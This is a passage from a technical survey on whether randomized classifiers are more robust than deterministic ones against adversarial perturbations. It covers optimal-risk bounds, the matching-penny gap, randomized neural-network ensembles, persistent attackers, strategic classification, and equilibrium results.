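| 2.5 | 0.0260 | 0.0193 | 0.0087 |
| 3 | 0.1098 | 0.0877 | 0.0366 |
| 3.5 | 0.2587 | 0.2283 | 0.0862 |
| 4 | not computed | 0.4083 | 0.1361 (1,000 images per digit) |

With ten classes, the exact calculation is too large. On CIFAR-10 at radius 4, the program took about three minutes with only pairs and almost three hours with groups of three, and it did not finish within a day with groups of four. Dai and colleagues therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the optimal risks. Leaving out large groups gives a lower bound on the randomized risk, because it corresponds to a game that is easier for the classifier, in which the attacker must show it a short list of labels that includes the true one.

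For an upper bound on the deterministic risk, they construct a conflict-free set at random. Each point $v$ has a weight $w_v$, and one repeatedly draws points with probabilities proportional to the weights. A point enters the set if it comes up before every point with which it conflicts. The expected mass of the set is

$$\sum_{v:\,w_v>0}\frac{\omega_v\,w_v}{w_v+\sum_{u\text{ in conflict with }v}w_u},$$

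so some deterministic classifier has at least this accuracy. The weights come from the linear program that uses only pairs. If they are all 0 or 1, the formula gives exactly the mass of the points with weight 1. If many are $\tfrac12$, it can be far too pessimistic. On the ring of five it gives an accuracy of $\tfrac13$, although the best deterministic classifier achieves $\tfrac25$.

On the full training sets, the two bounds nearly coincide at small radii. The upper bound rises sharply from radius 3.0 on MNIST and from 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Below these radii, any gap between deterministic and randomized classifiers must be small, and Dai and colleagues expect the two to perform about equally well. Above them, the bounds are too far apart to show whether a gap exists.

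At larger radii the linear program gives many images a value of $q$ near $\tfrac12$, but this is not evidence of a gap either. If two images of equal mass conflict only with each other, the values $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(1,0)$ are equally good, and a deterministic classifier can attain the second. The pairs of classes that conflict are more informative. On MNIST at radius 3, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 have much higher optimal risks than all others. If these were the only conflicts, the graph would be bipartite, with the nines on one side, and there would be no gap. On CIFAR-10 at radius 4, the highest risks include all three pairs among birds, deer and frogs, so triangles and odd rings are possible.

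Both data sets contain many groups of three or more, but these have little effect on the optimum. On CIFAR-10 at radius 3, Dai and colleagues find about 3 million groups of three and 10 million of four, and including them does not change the computed bound. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues obtain similar results for Euclidean and $\ell_\infty$ attacks in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024). With 100 images from each of the ten classes, adding groups of three to the pairs barely changes the computed risk as long as it is below 0.3. With 50 images from each of four classes, they can also compute the exact risk, and pairs alone give the same value in almost all cases up to a risk of about 0.3.

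García Trillos and colleagues also bound the error from leaving out large groups. If an optimal attack puts mass $s_k$ on groups of size $k$, limiting groups to size $L$ lowers the computed risk by at most

$$\sum_{k>L}\Big(\frac kL-1\Big)s_k .$$

When all three points of the triangle can meet, $s_3=\tfrac13$ and the bound for $L=2$ is $\tfrac16$, which equals the difference between the true risk of $\tfrac23$ and the value $\tfrac12$ computed from pairs alone. When pairs and larger groups give the same value, the randomized risk is easier to compute. But these calculations cover only randomized classifiers, so they do not show that a deterministic classifier can attain that risk.

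All these optimal risks are for the images in the data set, not for the distribution they come from. Adding images from the same distribution creates more conflicts. In the three-digit problem at radius 3, for example, using the full training set instead of 1,000 images per digit raises the optimal risk from 0.0877 to 0.1098. A small gap on the available images therefore does not rule out a larger one for the distribution.

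Trained networks are far from these optimal values. On three CIFAR-10 classes, Dai and colleagues find that an adversarially trained network has a loss of about 0.6 on its training images at a radius where the optimal risk is near 0. The bound on the ratio of the two risks implies that the best unrestricted deterministic classifier also has a risk near 0 there. The network's high loss must therefore come from its training or from the limited set of functions it can represent.

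## Randomization over a restricted set of classifiers

For two classes, the best unrestricted deterministic classifier is as robust as the best randomized one. In practice, classifiers come from a limited set, such as linear classifiers or neural networks with one architecture. The threshold classifier that replaces a mixture may lie outside that set, in which case the mixture can have lower adversarial risk than every deterministic classifier in the set.

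### The matching-penny gap

Suppose two classifiers both label an input correctly, and an attacker can fool either one with a permitted change to the input, but no single change fools both. If the defender picks one of the two with equal probability, the attacker has to guess which, and fails half the time. This is like the game of matching pennies, in which two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ.

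Gnecco Heredia and colleagues turn this into a measure of what a mixture gains. Let the mixture draw a classifier $f$ from a distribution $\mu$. For a labelled input $(x,y)$, let $V(x,y)$ be the set of classifiers that the attacker can fool, each with whatever move works against it. Let $m(x,y)$ be the largest share of the mixture that a single move can fool:

$$m(x,y)=\sup_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mu\{f:\ f(x')\ne y\}.$$

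The matching-penny gap at $(x,y)$ is the difference

$$\pi_\mu(x,y)=\mu\big(V(x,y)\big)-m(x,y).$$

It is never negative, because every classifier fooled at a single $x'$ belongs to $V(x,y)$. Writing $R_\varepsilon(\mu)$ for the adversarial risk of the mixture, we have

$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb E_{f\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(f)\big]-\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\rho}\big[\pi_\mu(x,y)\big].$$

To prove this, fix a labelled input $(x,y)$. An attacker who saw the draw before perturbing the input would succeed exactly when $f$ lies in $V(x,y)$, so the loss would be $\mu(V(x,y))$. Averaging this loss over the data gives the average adversarial risk of the members. An attacker who perturbs the input before the draw causes a loss of $m(x,y)$, which averages over the data to the risk of the mixture. The two losses at $(x,y)$ differ by $\pi_\mu(x,y)$.

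The identity holds for any number of classes. On the triangle of three points, for example, the half-and-half classifier is an even mixture of six deterministic classifiers, one for each order of the three labels. Each gives an overlap the label that comes earlier in its order. At every data point, the attacker can fool four of the six if it chooses a move for each classifier separately, but only three with a single move. The gap is therefore $\tfrac23-\tfrac12=\tfrac16$, which is the mixture's entire advantage.

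Now let $\mathcal H$ be the set of allowed deterministic classifiers and $R^*_{\mathcal H}$ the infimum of their adversarial risks. By the identity, a mixture of members of $\mathcal H$ has lower risk than $R^*_{\mathcal H}$ if and only if

$$\mathbb E\big[\pi_\mu\big]\;>\;\mathbb E_{f\sim\mu}\big[R_\varepsilon(f)\big]-R^*_{\mathcal H}.$$

The right side is how much worse the mixture's members are on average than the best classifier available. If two different classifiers are both optimal in $\mathcal H$, the right side is zero, so mixing them helps whenever the expected gap between them is positive. If one is optimal and the other's risk is higher by $\delta$, an even mixture needs an expected gap above $\delta/2$ to beat the optimal one. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) argues similarly for continuous losses that if a model class contains several optimal functions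 and no input is adversarial to all of them, a distribution over them does better than any one of them.

### Four points and two lines

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues illustrate the condition with four points in the plane, using Euclidean distance and $\varepsilon=1$. Class 1 has mass $\tfrac12$ at $(0,1)$. Class 0 has mass $\tfrac16$ at each of $(-2.7,\,1.1)$, $(2.7,\,1.1)$ and $(0,-2)$. The allowed classifiers are linear, so each one divides the plane along a straight line or gives every point the same label.

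No linear classifier has adversarial risk below $\tfrac13$. It must protect $(0,1)$, since otherwise its risk is at least $\tfrac12$. It then cannot protect both upper class-0 points, because it would have to label the whole segment between them 0, and the middle of that segment is only 0.1 away from $(0,1)$. Nor can it protect $(0,-2)$ together with one of the upper points, say the left one. Let the classifier answer 1 where $w_1u+w_2v+b>0$, with $w_1^2+w_2^2=1$, so that this expression is the signed distance of $(u,v)$ from the line. Protecting the three points requires

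$$w_2+b\ge1,\qquad 2.7w_1-1.1w_2-b\ge1,\qquad 2w_2-b\ge1 .$$

Adding the first and third inequalities gives $w_2\ge\tfrac23$. Adding the first two gives $2.7w_1\ge2+0.1w_2$, so $w_1\ge0.765$. Then $w_1^2+w_2^2\ge1.03$, which is impossible. The same argument applies to the right-hand point by symmetry. A linear classifier therefore leaves at least two class-0 points open to attack.

Two linear classifiers attain $\tfrac13$. The first, $f_1$, outputs 1 where $0.825u+0.565v+0.537>0$. The second, $f_2$, is its mirror image, with $-0.825u$ in place of $0.825u$. Both protect $(0,1)$, and each protects one of the upper class-0 points. The attacker can fool either classifier at $(0,-2)$, but no single move fools both, because their outputs are both 1 only where $v>-0.95$ and the attacker can raise the point only to $v=-1$.

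| Point | Mass | Loss of $f_1$ under attack | Loss of $f_2$ | Loss of the even mixture | Loss if 1 needs both votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,1)$, class 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(-2.7,1.1)$, class 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $(2.7,1.1)$, class 0 | 1/6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $(0,-2)$, class 0 | 1/6 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Adversarial risk | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |

The matching-penny gap is $\tfrac12$ at $(0,-2)$ and zero at the other points, so its expected value is $\tfrac1{12}$, and the mixture's risk is $\tfrac13-\tfrac1{12}=\tfrac14$. If $f_1$ has probability $p$, the risk is $\tfrac16\big(1+\max(p,1-p)\big)$, which is below $\tfrac13$ whenever $0<p<1$ and lowest at $p=\tfrac12$.

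The last column shows one of the mixture's threshold classifiers. It outputs 1 only where both members do, in the wedge above the two lines, and has adversarial risk 0. The other threshold classifier outputs 1 where at least one member does. An adversary can make it misclassify all three class-0 points, so its risk is $\tfrac12$. The two risks average $\tfrac14$, as they must by the threshold theorem. Randomizing helps here only because the wedge is not a linear decision region. A small neural network can represent the wedge, and over a set that includes that network, no mixture has lower risk than the best deterministic classifier on these data.

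### From risk 1 to risk 0

When the set of classifiers is restricted, randomizing can reduce the adversarial risk from 1 to 0, even with two classes. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with a single data point of class 1 at the origin. For each direction, the set contains a classifier that predicts 0 on the half-space touching the closed ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the origin in that direction, and 1 elsewhere. The attacker can fool any one of these classifiers by moving the data point to the point of contact, so each has adversarial risk 1. But that move fools no other classifier in the set. If the defender draws the direction uniformly in two or more dimensions, every move succeeds with probability zero, so the mixture has risk 0.

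Exact contact is needed only to reach the extreme value. In the plane, suppose each half-plane instead cuts into the disc and contains a 36-degree arc of its edge. Every classifier still has risk 1, now for open balls as well, but no move fools more than a tenth of the classifiers, so the mixture has risk 0.1. For unrestricted classifiers, by contrast, randomizing at most halves the risk, whatever the number of classes.

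The threshold theorem also covers this example. Inside the closed disc of the original version, the mixture outputs 1 with probability 1, so every threshold below 1 gives a classifier that labels the whole disc 1 and has risk 0. The classifier that always outputs 1 also has risk 0, but the restricted set contains none of these classifiers.

### When mixing cannot help

For two binary classifiers with decision regions $A$ and $B$, the even mixture has two threshold classifiers. One answers 1 on $A\cup B$ and the other on $A\cap B$, and the mixture's risk is the average of theirs. Comparing this with the identity above gives

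$$\mathbb E[\pi_\mu]=\tfrac12\Big(R_\varepsilon(A)+R_\varepsilon(B)-R_\varepsilon(A\cup B)-R_\varepsilon(A\cap B)\Big).$$

The expected gap is thus half the slack in the submodular inequality that Bungert and colleagues proved for the adversarial risk. In the four-point example, the gap is half of $\tfrac13+\tfrac13-\tfrac12-0$, which is $\tfrac1{12}$.

If the allowed set contains the union and the intersection of any two of its decision regions, no finite mixture of its classifiers has lower adversarial risk than the infimum over the set. A threshold classifier of a finite mixture is a weighted vote, so its region is the union of the intersections of regions from every group of members whose total weight is large enough. This region is therefore in the allowed set, and by the threshold theorem at least one such classifier has risk no higher than the mixture's.

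This closure condition holds for the set of all measurable classifiers, and for classifiers that store one label for each cell of a fixed grid. It fails for half-planes, whose intersections are wedges, and in general for neural networks of a fixed size. Two poor members of a closed set can still have a positive expected gap, but it can never exceed the average amount by which their risks exceed the lowest risk achievable in the set, so it is zero when both members are optimal.

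Parallel decision boundaries are a simpler case. Each allowed region consists of all points within distance $r$ of a fixed region, and only $r$ varies. These regions are nested, like those of the threshold classifiers, so the attacker never has to choose between members. The gap is therefore zero at every input, and the mixture's risk equals the average of its members' risks.

### How much a finite ensemble can gain

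For an ensemble of two, Dbouk and Shanbhag describe the best drawing probabilities completely. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the members' adversarial risks, and let $P$ be the mass of the inputs at which the attacker can fool either member but not both with one move. If the drawing probabilities are $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, the gap at these inputs is the smaller of the two, so the ensemble's risk is

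$$\alpha\eta_1+(1-\alpha)\eta_2-P\min(\alpha,1-\alpha).$$

The mixture's adversarial risk is linear in $\alpha$ on either side of $\tfrac12$, so one of $\alpha=0$, $\tfrac12$ or $1$ is always optimal. At $0$ and $1$ the defender uses only one classifier. The even mixture beats both classifiers exactly when $P>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$, and its risk is then $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$. For three classifiers, the same ten sets of probabilities always include an optimal one.

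With $M$ members, ordered so that $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, no choice of probabilities brings the risk below

$$c=\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k}.$$

To prove this, let $S_t$ be the set of members whose drawing probability exceeds $t$, and suppose it has $k\geq1$ members. At least one of them has risk $\eta_k$ or more, so with probability at least $\eta_k\geq ck$ over the data, the attacker can fool a member of $S_t$ and cause a loss above $t$. Integrating the probability of a loss above $t$ over $t$ gives the ensemble's risk. Integrating the size of $S_t$ gives the sum of the drawing probabilities, which is 1, so the risk is at least $c$.

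For two members, the bound is the smaller of $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2/2$, so adding a second classifier with at least twice the risk of the first cannot reduce the risk below $\eta_1$. If all $M$ members have the same risk $\eta$, the ensemble's risk is at least $\eta/M$, and it equals $\eta/M$ only if no move fools two of them.

### The first ensembles of neural networks

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues built an ensemble of two networks. They trained the first on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. They trained the second by ordinary training on images altered to fool the first. For each query, the ensemble used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of at most 8/255, they reported an accuracy under attack of 0.55, against 0.42 for the first network alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the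 figures were 0.40 and 0.26. Their theoretical argument for such mixtures applies to an attacker who is penalized for moving inputs.

Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked ensembles of this kind again in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) and found that the advantage was an artefact of the evaluation. Pinot and colleagues had used an attack that repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases the members' average training loss. For linear classifiers, this direction is a weighted average of the directions that fool each member, and following it may fool none of them.

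In the four-point example, if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are scored with the usual logistic loss, the move that most increases their average loss at $(0,-2)$ is straight up to $(0,-1)$, where both classifiers still predict 0. An evaluation based on this attack would find no error at that point and give the mixture a risk of $\tfrac16$ instead of $\tfrac14$.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC, goes through the ensemble's members from most to least probable. For each member, it pushes the image towards that member's nearest decision boundary and keeps the change if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. They prove that, for two-class linear ensembles whose members all label the original input correctly, ARC finds a harmful change whenever one exists. The table gives their results for ensembles trained by the 2020 method, as percentages of images classified correctly under attack.

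| Data | Largest pixel change | Single network | Ensemble, average-loss attack | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 4/255 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

Under the stronger attack, every ensemble is less accurate than the single network. The older attack did not reveal this even when run from ten random starting points, and still gave an accuracy of 62.95% on CIFAR-10. The best probability for the first network was 1, so the defender did best without the second.

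The bounds explain why. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper, the second network in this method has adversarial risk 1, since nothing in its training protects it against attacks on itself. If the two networks are used with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is at least 0.8 wherever the attacker can fool the first network and at least 0.2 elsewhere. If the first network is right under attack on at most 42% of images, the ensemble's accuracy is at most $0.42\cdot0.8+0.58\cdot0.2$, or about 0.45, so it could not have reached the reported 0.55. In the 2022 tests the first network's probability was about 0.9, and the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 40.71%, close to nine tenths of 45.66%, as if the second network had contributed nothing.

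Ensembles whose members look diverse can also fail. Dbouk and Shanbhag also mixed three published networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks designed for the others, but the ensemble's accuracy was 43.36% under the average-loss attack and 14.88% under ARC. An attack designed for one network may well fail against another, but the gap depends on whether any permitted perturbation fools both.

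In 2023 Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed a training method, BARRE, that follows from their formula for two-member ensembles. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole ensemble, including itself. This keeps the new network's own risk low while making joint attacks harder. The method also recomputes the probability of drawing each network during training. All the accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, under the ARC attack with pixel changes of up to 8/255.

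| Network type | One adversarially trained network | Random draw from independently trained networks | Random draw from BARRE networks | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% | 5 |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% | 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% | 4 |

These ensembles beat a single network of the same type but use four or five times the memory. Most of the gain comes from training several networks independently. The gain is small compared with what the bound permits. Five networks with a risk of 0.58 each could reach 0.116 under the bound, while the ResNet-20 ensemble has a risk of about 0.53. Perturbations that fool one network usually fool the others too, which keeps the matching-penny gap near 0.05. As with the earlier ensembles, a stronger attack could lower these accuracies further.

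### Attackers who try again

The adversarial risk counts one attempt per input, so it understates the error of a randomized classifier when the attacker can retry. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski et al., 2023) calls the advantage of retrying the "Nag Factor".

The paper compares a randomized defence with a fixed version that uses the same random numbers for every query. For an input chosen without regard to those numbers, the fixed version is right with the same probability $p$ as a single random draw, but its answer never changes. Over many inputs, its average accuracy stays at $\mathbb E[p]$, while that of the randomized version falls to $\mathbb E[p^N]$ after $N$ attempts on each input. The paper states the inequality between these accuracies for each input separately, but it holds only on average, because the fixed version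 is always wrong on some inputs. In experiments on CIFAR-10, randomized smoothing lost accuracy over repeated attempts even when each answer was a majority vote over 100 noisy copies of the image.

In the four-point example, the mixture loses its advantage once the attacker can make two attempts. Each attempt at a class-0 point succeeds with probability $\tfrac12$, so two attempts raise the mixture's risk to $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac38$, which is more than the $\tfrac13$ of a single linear classifier. The wedge's risk stays at 0. With unlimited attempts, the risk of any finite ensemble rises to the mass of inputs at which the attacker can fool at least one member, which is at least the risk of the worst member. Retries don't raise the risk of the mixture over all directions in the earlier example, because every attempt against it succeeds with probability zero.

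Fixing the random numbers can also reduce robustness, because an attacker who knows them faces a single deterministic classifier and the matching-penny gap disappears. Lucas and colleagues tested this by attacking fixed and random versions of three defences. With smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each answer used about five noisy copies. A defence based on an energy model also showed almost no difference. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it again with a generative model, kept 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with one. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. The experiment does not show whether the 21-point difference between fresh noise and a single pattern reflects a real matching-penny gap or an attack that works poorly against changing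 noise.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues reply that they study the expected error, the long-run error rate over many queries. This is the right measure when each error harms the defender and the attacker gets one attempt per input, as with a road sign that a car passes once. Repeated attempts matter more for a spam filter that an attacker can query freely. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* gives another reason to fix the randomness in advance: in critical decisions, the same input should always receive the same label.

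The number of draws also affects the measured accuracy of such defences. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) finds that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, can overstate the accuracy of a randomized defence because it accepts an altered image as adversarial after one wrong answer, even if the defence usually gets that image right. The paper instead evaluates each candidate image 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) saves the attacked images and scores them afterwards with any number of draws. Rescoring images saved from an earlier attack gave a substantially higher accuracy than originally reported.

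### People who pay to change their features

Strategic classification studies a related problem, in which the inputs describe people who want a favourable decision, such as loan approval. These people know the classifier and can change their features at a cost. The classifier's owner wants correct decisions, so the two sides' interests only partly conflict.

In strategic classification, randomizing can help with two classes even when every classifier is allowed. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives examples with a single numerical feature. In a simple case, half the applicants are unqualified and have the value 0, and the rest are qualified and have the value 1. Changing the value costs 1.5, and acceptance is worth 2. If the classifier accepts everyone with the value 1, all the unqualified applicants switch and half the decisions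 are wrong. No other deterministic rule does better. If it accepts the value 1 with probability 0.75, switching gains nothing on average, so the unqualified applicants keep the value 0. A quarter of the qualified applicants are wrongly rejected, for an error of 0.125. The threshold argument fails because these applicants weigh the chance of acceptance against the cost of switching, whereas the attacker in the usual model moves for free.

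Geary and Gouk study restricted sets in the 2026 revision of *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*. An even mixture of two classifiers has a lower error than the best deterministic classifier in the set exactly when mixing reduces the error below the two classifiers' average by more than that average exceeds the best classifier's error. This has the same form as the matching-penny condition. In one example, unqualified people form a cluster between two clusters of qualified people, and each classifier accepts everyone on one side of a cut. The best single cut has an error of 0.61 and the best even mixture has an error of 0.50, because an unqualified person can get past only one of the two cuts.

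Mixing discourages manipulation in other ways too. Some people would manipulate if it guaranteed acceptance, but not for a one-in-two chance. Others are already accepted by one of the two classifiers and don't think it worthwhile to manipulate to satisfy the second. The same effects can deter qualified people, so a mixture helps only where the people it discourages are mostly unqualified.

Geary and Gouk compared pairs of decision trees with the best single tree on three data sets, about credit, card fraud and house prices. Depending on the manipulation cost, the pairs were more accurate by up to 0.08, 0.13 and 0.15 respectively. The advantage vanished when this cost was very high or very low. Mixing more than two trees added little.

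On the card-fraud data, a single tree kept secret was initially at least as accurate as the published mixture. Once people had pooled about 100 observed decisions, they could work out which tree was in use, and its accuracy fell below the mixture's. The mixture does not lose accuracy in this way, because past decisions do not help people predict the next draw.

In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton (2026) considers a learner who updates the classifier after each person. When the number of rounds is limited, a randomized algorithm has a better guarantee on expected mistakes than any known for deterministic algorithms. Hutton also proves the first lower bound on mistakes that applies to randomized learners in this setting.

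## How optimal deterministic classifiers fit with the absence of pure equilibria

Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that a game between a deterministic binary classifier and an attacker has no pure equilibrium, and that randomized classifiers beat every deterministic one. Pydi and Jog later proved that a pure equilibrium does exist in another two-class game. Both results can hold because only the first game penalizes the attacker for attacking. The two papers also define a pure attack differently.

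Gnecco Heredia and colleagues explain the apparent conflict by stressing that some of the theorems hold only for very large sets of classifiers. That doesn't account for the 2020 result, which also has a very large set because it allows the sign of any continuous function as a classifier.

### A game in which attacks cost something

In the 2020 game, a classifier answers 1 where a continuous function $g$ is positive and 0 where it is negative. Points where $g$ is zero count as errors for both classes. An attack consists of two maps, one per class, and each map sends every input to a single place at most $\varepsilon$ away. The attacker's payoff is the classifier's error minus $\lambda\Omega$, where $\lambda$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and $\Omega$ is one of two penalties:

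- the mass penalty, which is the probability that the attack moves an input at all;
- the norm penalty, which is the average distance by which the attack moves inputs.

Pydi and Jog describe the penalty as a replacement for the limit $\varepsilon$, but Pinot and colleagues include both in their formulas. Pinot and colleagues take $\varepsilon<1$, so the gain from a successful attack always exceeds the penalty. They also assume that each class has full support, meaning it puts some mass near every point of the input space.

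The proof that no pure equilibrium exists looks at the inputs near the decision boundary. With the mass penalty it runs as follows:

1. Take any classifier and a best attack against it. The attacker leaves alone every input that the classifier already gets wrong, and every input that no permitted move can turn into an error. Moving either kind would cost $\lambda$ and gain nothing.
2. The attacker moves the remaining inputs across the boundary. The strip within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary on the side labelled 1 therefore loses all its class-1 inputs.
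3. Class-0 inputs in that strip were wrong from the start, so they stay. By the full-support assumption they have positive mass.
4. The classifier answers 1 in a strip that now contains only class 0. Relabelling the strip would lower its error, so the classifier is not a best reply to the attack.

Under the norm penalty the attacker moves inputs only as far as the boundary, and the strip empties in the same way.

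The argument doesn't apply to a constant classifier, which has no strip. Suppose both classes have the same input distribution, with class 1 making up 60% of the data. If the classifier always answers 1 and the attacker does nothing, neither can gain by deviating, so this is a pure equilibrium. No mixture has a lower penalized risk either, because every classifier has an error of at least 0.4 even when the attacker does nothing. Both theorems therefore need the assumption that the attacker can fool the classifier on some inputs that it labels correctly.

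In the second theorem, $f_1$ is a deterministic classifier and $f_2$ is a best reply to a best attack against $f_1$. With the mass penalty, a mixture that uses $f_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $f_2$ otherwise has a strictly lower penalized risk than $f_1$ alone for every $\alpha$ between $\max(\lambda,1-\lambda)$ and 1.

In their proof, Pinot and colleagues build an $f_2$ that relabels only the strip on one side. The gain comes from the class-0 inputs in that strip, which $f_1$ misclassifies without any perturbation. Against the mixture, the attacker must either accept a success rate of $\alpha$ on these inputs or incur the penalty $\lambda$ to move them somewhere both classifiers are wrong. The gain is at least $1-\alpha$ times the mass of these inputs. Since $1-\alpha$ must be smaller than $\lambda$, this lower bound goes to zero as $\lambda$ does.

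### Why the threshold argument fails

For two classes and a free attack, the risk of a randomized classifier equals the average risk of its threshold classifiers. A charge breaks this equality. Suppose a randomized classifier labels an unmoved input correctly for certain, and the best move within reach makes it wrong with probability $s$. Under the mass penalty the attack yields

$$\max(0,\;s-\lambda),$$

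because the attacker pays $\lambda$ whether or not the attack succeeds. Of the threshold classifiers, the attacker can fool a share $s$. An attacker who faces one of them knows which it is and pays only when the attack will work. The average yield is therefore

$$s(1-\lambda)=s-s\lambda ,$$

which is larger whenever $0<s<1$. With $s=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.2$, the attack yields 0.3 against the randomized classifier and 0.4 on average against its threshold classifiers. Randomizing makes the attacker pay for failures.

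The earlier example of a red point at 0 and a blue point at 1, with equal masses and $\varepsilon=0.6$, shows the effect. A deterministic classifier must give one label to each input that the attacker can move both points to, so the attacker can always fool it on one of the points, and its penalized risk is at least $\tfrac12(1-\lambda)$. A cut at 0.65 attains this bound. Against an even mixture of cuts at 0.35 and 0.65, every attack succeeds with probability at most $\tfrac12$, so the mixture's penalized risk is $\max(0,\tfrac12-\lambda)$, and no classifier has a lower one.

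| Charge $\lambda$ | Best deterministic classifier | Best randomized classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

With $\lambda=0.2$, this game has an equilibrium in which only the classifier randomizes. The attacker moves both points to 0.5, where any answer is wrong half the time, and the payoff after the penalty is 0.3. The even mixture limits the payoff of every attack to 0.3. The data lack full support, but spreading a little mass over the whole line would change the risks only slightly.

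A best deterministic classifier still exists in this example for every $\lambda$. This is compatible with the 2020 theorem, by which some mixture beats each deterministic classifier, including the best one.

The averaging argument also limits how much randomizing can gain. In general, let $s_0$ be the probability of error at the unmoved input and $s$ the highest probability of error within reach. The randomized classifier's penalized loss is $\max(s_0,s-\lambda)$, and the average loss of its threshold classifiers is $s_0+(s-s_0)(1-\lambda)$. The average is larger by at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, with equality when $s-s_0=\lambda$. So over all Borel classifiers, the best deterministic one is worse than the best randomized one by at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is never more than $\tfrac14$. The two-point example attains this bound at $\lambda=0.5$. The norm penalty never exceeds $\lambda\varepsilon$,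 so neither does the advantage of randomizing under that penalty. Both bounds go to zero as $\lambda$ does.

The drawing that Pinot and colleagues use to motivate mixtures omits the penalty, and by its counts a deterministic classifier does best. They count 8 successful attacks against the ordinary Bayes classifier, 7 after adversarial training, and an average of 6.5 against an even mixture of the Bayes classifier and a second one. Of the 8 attacks on the Bayes classifier, 2 also succeed against the second classifier, and 3 new attacks work only against the second. There would therefore be 5 successful attacks against the second classifier alone, fewer than against the mixture.

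### An optimal classifier without an equilibrium

Without the penalty, an optimal deterministic classifier exists for two classes, but an equilibrium also requires an attack that does equally well when the attacker commits first. Whether such an attack exists can depend on whether the attacker may split the mass at a single input.

Let class 0 have mass $\tfrac12$ at 0, let class 1 have mass $\tfrac14$ at each of −1 and 1, and let $\varepsilon=0.6$. Always answering 0 gives a risk of $\tfrac12$. Nothing does better. Let $r_0$, $r_-$ and $r_+$ again be the guaranteed probabilities of a correct answer, here at 0, −1 and 1. The middle point can meet either neighbour, so the accuracy under attack is

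$$\tfrac12r_0+\tfrac14r_-+\tfrac14r_+=\tfrac14(r_0+r_-)+\tfrac14(r_0+r_+)\le\tfrac12 .$$

Suppose the attacker must commit first and cannot split the mass at any point. The middle point can then coincide with only one neighbour, say at −0.5. The classifier predicts class 0 there, because class 0 has mass $\tfrac12$ and class 1 only $\tfrac14$, and it labels the other neighbour correctly. Its error is $\tfrac14$, the most that any attack of this kind can force. The attacker can force an error of $\tfrac12$ by moving second, so the game has no pure equilibrium, even though the constant classifier is optimal.

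An attacker who can split mass moves half of the middle point's mass to −0.5 and half to 0.5, and moves each outer point to the nearer of these two positions.

| Place | Mass of class 0 | Mass of class 1 | Error forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The forced error is now $\tfrac12$, and this attack and the constant classifier form an equilibrium. Only the attacker needs to randomize. Flipping a coin to decide where the middle point goes has the same effect as splitting it, because the expected error depends only on the average distribution of the attacked data.

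The two papers therefore use "pure" differently. For Pinot and colleagues, a pure attack is a pair of maps, so splitting a point requires a mixed strategy. For Pydi and Jog, a pure attack is a pair of attacked distributions, which may already contain split points. The equilibrium above is pure under Pydi and Jog's definition but mixed under that of Pinot and colleagues.

The attacker needs to split mass here because half of the mass sits at one point. If class 0 is instead uniform between −0.05 and 0.05, a map can send the left half of that interval to −0.5 and the right half to 0.5. The attacker then forces an error of $\tfrac12$ without randomizing.

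### Matching the two classes

The attack in the last example pairs equal masses of the two classes and brings each pair together. For two classes in $\mathbb R^d$ this is always an optimal way to attack, and the optimal risk is the greatest mass that can be paired. A matching pairs some of the mass of $\rho_0$, the class-0 part of the data distribution, with an equal mass of $\rho_1$, so that the members of each pair are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Then

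$$R^*=\text{greatest matched mass}=\inf_{B\text{ closed}}\Big[\rho_1(B^c)+\rho_0\{x:\mathrm{dist}(x,B)\le2\varepsilon\}\Big].$$

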